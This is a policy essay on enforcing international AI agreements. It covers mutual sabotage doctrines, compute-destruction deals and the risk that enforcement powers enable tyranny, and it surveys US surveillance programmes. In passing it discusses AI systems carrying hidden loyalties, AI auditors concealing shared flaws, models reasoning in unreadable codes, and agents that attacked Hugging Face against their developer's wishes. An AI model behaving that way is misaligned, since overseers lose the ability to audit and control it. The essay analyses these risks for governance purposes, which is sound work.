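In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Iranian authorities reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. Within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

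In these cases force delayed the nuclear programmes, usually by months or a few years, but the 1981 and 2025 attacks also made the remaining work harder to monitor. A similar delay to AI development could be valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer. Data centres are also easier to damage than a plant inside a mountain, and few factories could supply replacement chips. But an attacker could not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, or any copies of the model already stored elsewhere. Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. We can therefore learn something from these cases about enforcing an AI treaty against a small state, but very little about bombing a data centre in China or the United States.

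### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers can restrain one another without a treaty. A state that races to superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it might gain such an advantage that its rivals could no longer defend themselves. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and knowing this should discourage each state from racing.

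The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Saboteurs could secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

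They recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. Following this advice would make a state's own data centres easier to attack, but a rival with good information is less likely to attack out of unfounded fear, and an attack on a remote site would kill fewer people.

MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence because the saboteur must act before the dangerous system is finished. Acting too early could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model, but if the saboteur waits too long, copies of the finished system could survive elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries and demand constant adjustment. They consider preparing a cyberattack on a data centre a comparatively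 tame technical task.

Sabotage also leaves the saboteur's own project intact. A state could claim to be preventing a catastrophe when it was really trying to win the AI race, and its victim would have good reason to suspect this and retaliate.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to remove that advantage by making both sides lose their chips together. The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD, and recommends that governments enter it deliberately.

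Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes an arrangement between the United States and China. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either government caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The cheating government could then do the same.

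Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from this destruction, with shares set by the balance of power before the deal. In Davidson's account of the plan, by 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's active compute and 80 per cent of the stored chips, while China would have 20 per cent and 8 per cent. Mutual destruction of the active chips would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

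This difference gives the two countries unequal reasons to use the switch. An American government that wanted its old lead back might be tempted to use it. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project, worries instead that China might trigger the destruction, because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China might also fear that an unstable American president would do it on impulse. Either government would be accepting a definite vulnerability to its main rival to avoid an uncertain danger from AI.

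### Disputes that fall short of cheating

1a3orn's main objection is that Plan A details how to destroy chips but has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators find the work acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it because they rely on testing a model before anyone uses it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they shout, bargain and threaten each other, Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

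The plan gives no reason to expect that call to end well. 1a3orn compares the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results from a plain contest of strength, and asks whether the plan amounts to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. The gap may also be hard to fill, because two parties have nobody to break a tie, and neither government would want to give the deciding vote to a third country that might side with the other.

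Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice. He offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and said the team might work on the question later. He argued that even without a better procedure, public research and MACD would be a significant improvement over the present situation.

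His reply addresses whether the deal would be better than no deal, but not the objection that cautious governments would refuse to sign without knowing how they would settle disputes. 1a3orn repeated that objection in response. The MIRI agreement has a more detailed procedure but the same gap, because its Council can do nothing when its two founding members disagree.

1a3orn also argues that governments would have no clear signal that the other side had cheated. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other has radar that can do this. Evidence of a forbidden advance in AI might instead be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A government would then hesitate to destroy a rival's chips over a real violation, and would suspect some other motive if a rival destroyed its chips.

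A fixed limit on training compute reduces this problem, because a training run either exceeds the limit or doesn't. The MIRI agreement sets such a limit, but the limit also bans many models that may be harmless. Plan A allows AI to keep improving, so governments have to judge each new technique.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson objects that if Plan A broke down, the situation would be much more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The plan holds back AI software from about 2030 to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving AI, while companies keep building data centres. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder that piles up while people hold back a fire.

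The project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows by a factor of K, the explosion speeds up by a factor of

s = 5^(log₁₀ K)

By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, so s would be 5², or 25. By 2040 it would have about 10,000 times as much, and s would be 5⁴, or 625. The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column shows the result if each tenfold increase in compute made the explosion only three times faster.

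| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion at fivefold | Length at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so both rates are guesses, and applying either to a 10,000-fold increase is a large extrapolation. But even the slower rate leaves little time to respond in 2040, and the five days the MIRI agreement allows for a first explanation would be too long.

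Software would accumulate too. Under Plan A, researchers publish their methods, and the Consortium, the group of governments that runs the deal, decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could apply all the forbidden methods at once. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips, more of them could try this, and each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another was about to.

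How much the objection matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly increase the danger. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the stored-up compute could greatly increase the danger.

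Davidson had raised this problem in comments on a draft. The project's answer is MACD, which would destroy the extra chips before anyone could use them for a race.

### Whether the threat would work

Davidson doubts this answer because governments would have to detect a violation within days or even hours, while the cheat might have millions of capable AI systems searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. They would also have to destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them or get the results out. Plan A's slow connections would make it difficult to smuggle out a whole model, but a description of a better training method could be short enough to pass through.

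A third AI power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within America's reach and others within China's. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's chips by itself, and it could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the cheat's chips would decide not to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a state from attacking first, but under MACD a state must attack first to punish a cheat, so that fear protects the cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. Destroying the American data centres would not even help China win, since the reserves in cold storage favour the United States.

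The punishment would also have to go well beyond data centres. Surviving chip factories and robots could quickly replace what was destroyed, so Plan A places them in zones that the rival can easily destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would wipe out most of the physical economy. Leaders would do this only if they were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was intolerably dangerous, and the leaders in office might not be the ones who had signed the deal. If they hesitated for a few days, the cheating side could succeed.

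As one remedy, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also give machines the power to destroy much of two economies on evidence that human experts might dispute, even though the plan is meant to keep powerful AI under human control. An automatic response also needs an unmistakable trigger, and 1a3orn's objection gives reason to doubt that the governments would have one.

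His other proposal is to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would limit the build-up of hardware that could fuel rapid AI progress, and governments could add chips later much more easily than they could get rid of existing data centres. But better software can leak to secret projects. Greater computing power also allows developers to use large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient models may reason in internal codes that people can't follow. Davidson leans towards starting with software but is unsure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

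The MIRI agreement restricts research and can cap chip production, so a country that broke away would have fewer new chips and research advances to exploit. The agreement would still leave existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a country might advance too quickly for others to stop it. If members dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the team rejected this option to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

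### How likely a breakdown is

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Individual team members give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening in the first place.

A 48 per cent risk over ten years equals about 6.3 per cent a year, if the risk is the same every year. The chance of failure would then reach 73 per cent after twenty years and 86 per cent after thirty. These figures overstate the chance of a sudden race, because serious impairment does not always mean collapse. But on Davidson's argument, later failures would be the most dangerous, because the world would have the most chips by then.

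The project uses a similar argument against halting AI. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports its view that a full pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the race might then resume in worse political conditions. A longer pause would also give secret projects more time to succeed. The MIRI agreement might be more or less stable than Plan A, but its supporters want it to be able to last for decades. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, its yearly risk of failure could be no more than about 0.35 per cent, roughly an eighteenth of the rate implied for Plan A.

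Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. They think leaders who suspected a secret project might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

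## How the enforcement apparatus could become a dangerous state

An agreement that lasted for decades would keep its registers, inspectors and switches in place throughout, and unknown future leaders would inherit them. Critics fear that some of those leaders would turn the apparatus on their own people and never give it up.

An enforcement apparatus could become a dangerous state in five steps. First, officials monitor what people do with AI. Second, the government keeps the strongest systems for itself. Third, it cuts its opponents off from the remaining systems. Fourth, AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have disobeyed. Finally, no rival, defector or ruler's death can bring the regime down. A government could stop at any step, and a register of chips covers only a small part of this route.

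### Reading what people do with AI

A register shows who owns the large clusters. Plan A also calls for tapping the cables inside data centres to learn what the chips are doing, and 1a3orn fears that this could let governments read most of what people do with AI.

Open-weight models currently offer a way out, because a company can run one on its own servers. Few people do this, but 1a3orn compares such models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. If enough ordinary people encrypt their messages, using encryption doesn't make anyone a suspect, and a person who comes under threat can switch to it. A ban on new open-weight models would gradually remove this option as the existing ones became outdated.

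One critic, who helped advise Washington on chip export controls, thinks supporters of chip controls are wrong to compare chips with uranium. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the fuel without knowing what anyone does with the electricity, so the controls don't affect the public. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and the danger lies in what people do with them. The critic spent months looking for a technique that would expose only the dangerous uses, and concluded that probably none exists. The secure cluster that Baker and colleagues propose for analysing traffic is an attempt at something close, but nobody has yet proved that it works.

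Monitoring computation doesn't always require reading conversations. An inspector who only wants to know whether a cluster is training a new model can learn a good deal by checking its cables and power use and rerunning a few of its jobs. Inspectors need to read the conversations when they also want to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research or crimes. How much a government sees therefore depends on how much powerful AI it lets people use.

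The privacy problem would not arise at once. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is no expert, expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Officials could not start reading what people typed until better monitoring allowed the data centres to reopen.

### Keeping the strongest systems

Whoever issues licences can also grant exemptions. In the Plan A scenario, the Consortium decides that the AI systems it releases to the public should be bad at AI research. This restriction is sound on safety grounds, because systems that are good at AI research could start an intelligence explosion. But laboratories would presumably still build and study systems that are better at it, and the people supervising that work would have access that the public lacked.

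National security is the obvious excuse for concentrating power. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional scenario in which an American company automates AI research in 2029 and Chinese competitors follow within months. The American government, afraid of being overtaken, combines all the country's AI development in Project Fortress, which can begin without anyone planning a dictatorship.

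A complete ban gives a government less room to build superintelligence itself than a licensing system does. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a reply to critics on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for stopping states from building superintelligence too. A government that built one anyway would be breaking the treaty, and other members would be searching for its project. This protection is weakest for the United States and China, where it matters most, because each could block a formal finding against itself.

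Plan A has a different defence, which is to let other companies catch up with the leader. Companies would publish their research, and none could exceed a shared limit on computing power. Alexander reports the project's forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. If one government then misused its AI, companies elsewhere would have systems nearly as good.

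The AI Futures Project expects the present race to lead to exclusive control if a company manages to make its AI obedient. A tiny group, or even one person, would then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. On that view, the enforcement apparatus would prevent the monopoly that critics expect it to create. But the forecast of ten companies depends on governments enforcing the publication rule for years, including against their own contractors and armed forces.

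### Cutting opponents off

Once businesses, newspapers and political campaigns rely on AI, a government could ruin them by cutting off their access. Plan A's most dramatic switch is poorly suited to this, because each country would hold the switch that shuts down the other's chips. An American president would struggle to use a switch held by China to silence a single American newspaper, and shutting down whole data centres would also hurt the president's supporters.

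Ordinary licensing powers could give officials leverage over data centres and their customers. Officials could delay a permit, find fault with a data centre's security or warn its owner about a particular customer, and they might never have to explain why. The MIRI agreement would increase dependence on official approval by moving the chips of many smaller owners into larger monitored sites. A university that had run its own cluster would then need the continued goodwill of the operator of a site that officials could close.

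Alexander writes that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. It allowed the model back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The fear may well have been justified, but critics worry that outsiders would find it hard to tell a justified ban from a vindictive one.

The state could also control people through their income. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a long criticism of the plan by Krier, an AI policy specialist who works for an AI company. He points out that in the scenario each American could receive $1 million a year by 2035, paid for by permits that the state sells. The paper replies that Plan A does not propose to nationalise AI companies. This does not address the danger, because a government that supplied most of people's income could threaten to stop paying them, whoever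 owned the companies.

Foreign providers might help people cut off by their own government. Alexander is not very hopeful about this, because American officials can order foreign companies to block American users, and he says the companies always comply. A VPN can disguise a user's location by routing traffic through another country, but mostly the technically skilled would use one.

Officials can use denial as repression only if they can single people out and the courts let them. An American company that lost its licence could sue. Krier mocks a suggestion in one of the plan's appendices that courts might serve as a "backstop", since judicial review already exists. He seems right that the idea is old, but its age counts in its favour. It is harder to say what would serve as a backstop in China, where the Communist Party controls the courts.

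### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a brutal ruler needs soldiers to fire, clerks to process arrest orders, and engineers to keep the power on. Some of these people refuse, and others warn the intended victims. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this restraint by doing their work. They use "coup" broadly, to include an elected leader illegally escaping the limits on his power.

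They describe three ways AI could make this easier. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the whole government. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of human helpers matters. Suppose that a coup needs n people, and that each has an independent chance q of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that nobody does so is

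(1 − q)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the plot, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 per cent. This calculation underestimates how often large plots succeed, because real people do not decide independently. Soldiers watch what their comrades do, and a ruler picks loyal units. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people is more likely to succeed, because fewer people have the chance to refuse.

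A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to find. Plan A would let everyone read the code used to train a model, but one of its authors conceded in the discussion of the reply to Krier that most of the training data would be in an "opaque database". People could inspect it fully only with help from AI systems, and if those systems shared the hidden loyalty, they could report that they had found nothing wrong. A commenter argued that auditors would learn more from a finished model's parameters than from its training code, which reveals little about what the model has learned by trial and error. Plan A would keep those parameters private.

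AI that replaces people must also obey, and the incidents of July 2026 suggest that its obedience is far from certain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing what OpenAI wanted. A ruler who dismissed his army and relied on such systems might lose control of them, which is the catastrophe the apparatus is meant to prevent. That risk gives some protection against tyranny now, but the protection would disappear if safety research succeeded, because a method that makes AI reliably obedient would also work for a tyrant.

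This step does not require a treaty or a register of chips. A president could automate an army while leaving the AI industry alone, and a company's executives could attempt a coup. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect power to concentrate anyway: AI could replace human workers, and AI-driven research could give a few groups a lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour more oversight, including audits for hidden loyalties and rules against AI systems that help with coups. Their argument therefore supports some parts of the apparatus and counts against others.

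The checks are already weak in China. Friedman disputes the AI Futures Project's statement that power would not concentrate there by default, saying it is true only if "power" means control of the world's most advanced AI. Within the country, the Party sees AI as a way to manage social stability and strengthen the state, and AI could concentrate still more power in the Party's hands. Plan A would make the Chinese government one of the two main enforcers.

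### Outlasting rivals and successors

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines why governments that try to control nearly every part of life have so far ended or at least softened. War destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the original programme. People under such regimes, including some senior officials, could also compare their lives with life in freer and richer countries.

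Each of these weaknesses has a possible remedy. Better surveillance could expose disloyal officials before they rose to the top, and longer lives for leaders could postpone the succession. Caplan regarded world government as the most dangerous change, because it would leave no outside world to defeat the regime in war, shelter refugees or set an example.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a dominant institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Lock-in means a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse. An AI system's goals are stored as digital information, which can be copied exactly, so the institution could consult an unaltered copy whenever a new question arose. It could thereby avoid the gradual change that occurs in a human dynasty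 as each generation understands its founder a little differently.

Copies also make errors easy to correct. Suppose that an institution keeps three copies of its founding goals and follows the majority. If each copy has a chance p of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that at least two fail together is

3p² − 2p³

With p at one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, and with five copies it falls to about one in a hundred million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but they would all share any flaw in the original, and someone with access to every copy could make the same change to all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that AGI can be made to reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do.

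Some critics would rather accept a higher risk from AI because an authoritarian state could become permanent. The former adviser on export controls thinks a lasting authoritarian society could be worse than no future at all, because it could involve vast suffering and very little liberty.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, describes this danger in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He said that people frightened of nuclear weapons or AI would ask for a world government, and that controlling AI would mean logging every keystroke. When Douthat asked whether Thiel might be building the Antichrist's tools by investing in military and surveillance technology, Thiel said he didn't think so.

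Neither of the main plans would create the state Thiel describes. Both begin with two hostile powers that keep their own armies and watch each other closely, so the outside rival in Caplan's account would still exist. But this monitoring would do little to protect people from their own governments. Krier observes that Plan A's verification is designed to catch countries that break the deal, with little to prevent abuse of power. China could crush protests at home, and as long as it registered every chip, American inspectors would have no violation to report.

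The two powers might also find that they share interests. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay argued that for every plan that spreads power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that governments would always prefer the second. The commenter asked why China would sign Plan A with its privacy rules when it could sign the same deal without them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing power, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than one global dictator. He agreed that AGI tends to concentrate power and that resisting this would be very hard.

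His answer seems fair, but it depends on the two governments remaining real rivals. If each agreed to ignore what the other did at home, their competition would no longer protect anyone else.

### Whether governments already have these powers

The strongest reply to these concerns is that the power they describe is not new. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* calls a ban on one line of research a "drop in the bucket" for states that already regulate an enormous number of activities. Governments have banned chemical weapons and signed nuclear arms treaties without becoming totalitarian. It also says that a ban need not be invasive if it comes soon, while the most advanced AI still takes a huge number of specialised chips.

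This argument is persuasive for chips and data centres, but less so for the MIRI agreement's limits on research, under which governments would have to stop people from teaching or publishing certain ideas. Inspectors of AI research would have to interview scientists and ask what they had been thinking about, whereas chemical weapons inspectors visit factories. Few people would face such an interview, but this is an unusual power for a democracy to have.

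The Plan A reply to Krier goes further, arguing that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. A president can use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to take over a company's work. He can also destroy the company's income by using export controls to block the release of a model. The reply argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see anyway. Companies would become harder to bully, because outsiders could check whether a banned model was more dangerous than its competitors.

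The claim does not distinguish between what a government could do and what it can do easily. A commenter pointed out that a president who uses such powers loses a great deal of political support and might be defeated in court. This happened to President Truman in 1952, during the Korean War, when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the country's steel mills. Another commenter pointed out that officials can compel a company to hand over recorded private chats if they have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. Without such a reason, they would have to lie to the company to get the chats, whereas a tap would give them the data directly.

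A would-be tyrant would therefore gain mostly speed and secrecy. At present, an official who wants someone's messages has to involve a company, whose lawyers can object and whose employees can talk to reporters. Whether a tap would bypass those people depends on who operates it and who sees what it collects. If foreign inspectors and the public saw only totals and training code, as the authors intend, they would struggle to notice if the host government was also reading its citizens' messages.

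One participant in the discussion thought that competition would protect privacy. European governments would want to use AI for their own secrets without other governments listening, so they would pay for careful auditing, and companies could offer the same protection to everyone else. 1a3orn doubted that foreigners would get the benefit, and did not think China, the EU or the United States valued privacy enough to compete over it. 1a3orn thought small companies were more likely to offer privacy, but that they would struggle without open-weight models. 1a3orn called the chance that governments would leave such models legal "pretty low", with or without Plan A.

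Krier's deeper objection is that, although commercial monopolies are bad, the horrors of the past came more often from the state. He argues that taking power from companies and giving it to officials only changes who holds it. He prefers the trial and error by which societies have usually adapted, with precautions for a few risks such as engineered diseases.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against what they call non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think it would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall. They also think it would reduce competition and leave society dependent on a few providers, so that one failure or theft could do widespread damage. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving the defences of the systems an attacker would target.

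This advice rests on their expectation that AI will change the world slowly, over decades, which leaves time for defences to catch up. If a company could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year, there might be time for only one attempt at getting the defences right. One of Plan A's authors thinks they disagree with Krier mostly because Krier doubts that AI will become as capable as they expect. That can't be the whole explanation. A commenter who firmly expects superintelligence was also sceptical of Plan A, partly because the more powerful the technology becomes, the more it matters who controls access to it.

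When pressed, the author conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that it would be "a genuine downside of Plan A" if this turned out badly.

### What a register does not decide

Alexander complains that critics call chip rules a surveillance state without saying which rule does the damage. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulation among American industries to the 95th. A chip expert he consulted put the change at 20th to 95th. He also lists rules the Trump administration issued in January 2026 as part of its decision to sell certain chips to China. By his account, they require chipmakers to verify who their customers are, certify that the buildings are secure and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. As far as he knows, none of the people who denounced Plan A had objected to those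 rules.

He is right that a list of chips is a long way from tyranny, but some steps toward tyranny are closer than others, and the list would give a state a useful start on some of them.

| Step | What a chip register supplies | What a government would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what people do | The address and owner of each large cluster | Install taps that expose users' text, keep the records and attach names to them |
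| Keeping the strongest systems | A list of everyone able to train a large model | Forbid others to train, exempt its own projects and hide them from foreign inspectors |
| Cutting opponents off | A list of the sites they depend on | Gain the power to refuse individual customers, and keep courts from interfering |
| Replacing people who refuse | Almost nothing | Give AI systems the work of soldiers and officials, and make them loyal to the ruler |
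| Outlasting rivals | Nothing | Eliminate or buy off foreign rivals and control the succession |

The register mainly helps a government keep advanced AI to itself. A government that knows where all the large clusters are can be sure that nobody else is training a rival model, which is as useful for keeping a monopoly as for enforcing safety rules. It needs different equipment to read conversations. Building an automated army is a separate project, which legislators could reject without weakening the controls on chips.

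Separate decisions protect the public only if someone can block them. The former adviser on export controls thinks strict control of computing power is especially dangerous during democratic backsliding, when elected leaders weaken the courts, the press and fair elections. Politicians could then use the new powers to stay in power permanently. The adviser still considers some export rules and identity checks on buyers justifiable. The objection becomes stronger as the controls become stricter and the institutions around them weaker.

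The safeguards are also the easiest part of a plan to lose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicts that most people will reduce the plan to a few sentences. The first four are that the world should slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the main sources of computing power and threaten to destroy the chips of anyone who cheats. These four omit public research and privacy for users. A politician working from this summary could leave out those safeguards and still believe he had adopted the whole plan.

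In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to prepare for a slowdown without building the enforcement apparatus first. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and one of their five tests for a policy is that it should not set up a new regulatory body that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They would still speed up work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other could make a deal later.

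This leaves the most dangerous powers unassigned for as long as possible. It also means governments might assign them during an emergency, with the devices ready and very little time to argue about who should control them. The MIRI team would rather settle the rules early, while chips are still the main thing to watch. But starting early gives today's leaders the register and gives their successors many more years to find other uses for it.

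## What past surveillance and control regimes did with their powers

Governments have run registers, inspections and mass monitoring for decades, and officials have often used them for purposes nobody mentioned at the start. American surveillance of communications is the most fully documented case, because courts, auditors and leakers have each exposed parts of it.

### The telephone-records programme

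After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting records of nearly every American phone call. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, approved the collection. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

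An analyst would start with a phone number linked to terrorism and follow its contacts up to three steps out. If every number has 75 contacts, three steps reach 75 + 75² + 75³ numbers, or about 428,000. The NSA said it started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. At that rate its searches could have reached up to 128 million numbers, though many of the contacts would have overlapped.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, found no case in which the NSA's collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Perez (2014) reported that in seven years the programme had helped to identify one terrorist, whom the board thought the police would have found anyway. The board also called the programme illegal, but two of its five members disagreed with its conclusions, according to ABA Journal's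 *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. Defenders said the records also helped investigators rule out connections inside the United States, which is useful but hard to count.

The NSA did not follow the court's rules. Papers declassified in 2013 show that it had been checking each day's new records against an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. The agency had told the court that all of them did. The judges relied on the agency's description of its own system and did not learn for nearly three years that it was wrong.

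In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request particular ones from them. The NSA had already shut down this version of the program when the oversight board found in 2020 that it had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, also covers the content of messages. It lets American agencies order phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of selected foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year, but no judge reviews individual targets. When a target writes to an American, that message is stored too, and the FBI and other agencies can later search the collected data for that American's messages without a warrant.

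Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, 30 per cent more than two years earlier, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of these targets, but its searches have caused most of the controversy. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, people who had taken part in the attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress, victims of crime and 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". It had already found tens of thousands of improper searches in 2017 and 2018.

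The number of searches then fell steeply. The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These figures count each search term once, however often the FBI used it, so they are not directly comparable with the 278,000. More than half of the fall came before Congress passed a reform law in April 2024. That law largely wrote the FBI's own new procedures into statute and also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

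The same law widened the power in other ways. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that it lets the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. It also added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, and the court approved surveillance for that purpose in April 2025.

The fall in searches may also be smaller than it looks. On 17 March 2026 the court ruled that using filters to narrow a large set of results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Analysts had used the filters without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Unlogged searches are missing from the yearly count, and auditors cannot review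 them. Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet crediting the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance. The government was legally required to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had not done so by late October.

The case that Section 702 prevented harm is stronger than the case for the telephone programme. The same oversight board judged it valuable in 2014 and said that it had helped uncover terrorist plots. Officials credit it with stopping attacks and with finding the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Key US surveillance law expires after Congress fails to agree on extension* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 material. That figure measures how much officials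 use the material, not how many attacks they stopped, and outsiders cannot check most of the individual cases.

Proposals for new powers often include an expiry date as a safeguard. Congress tested this safeguard in 2026, when it let Section 702 lapse on 12 June. The day before, the House had voted 218 to 198 against a short extension, largely because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for the law collapsed, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by November the party's leaders on the intelligence committees were again pushing to renew it.

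The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. A transition clause in the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), and the order of March 2026 runs for a year. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. Before the lapse, two Senate committee chairmen had asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The expiry date forced a debate, but it gave legislators much less control than it seemed to.

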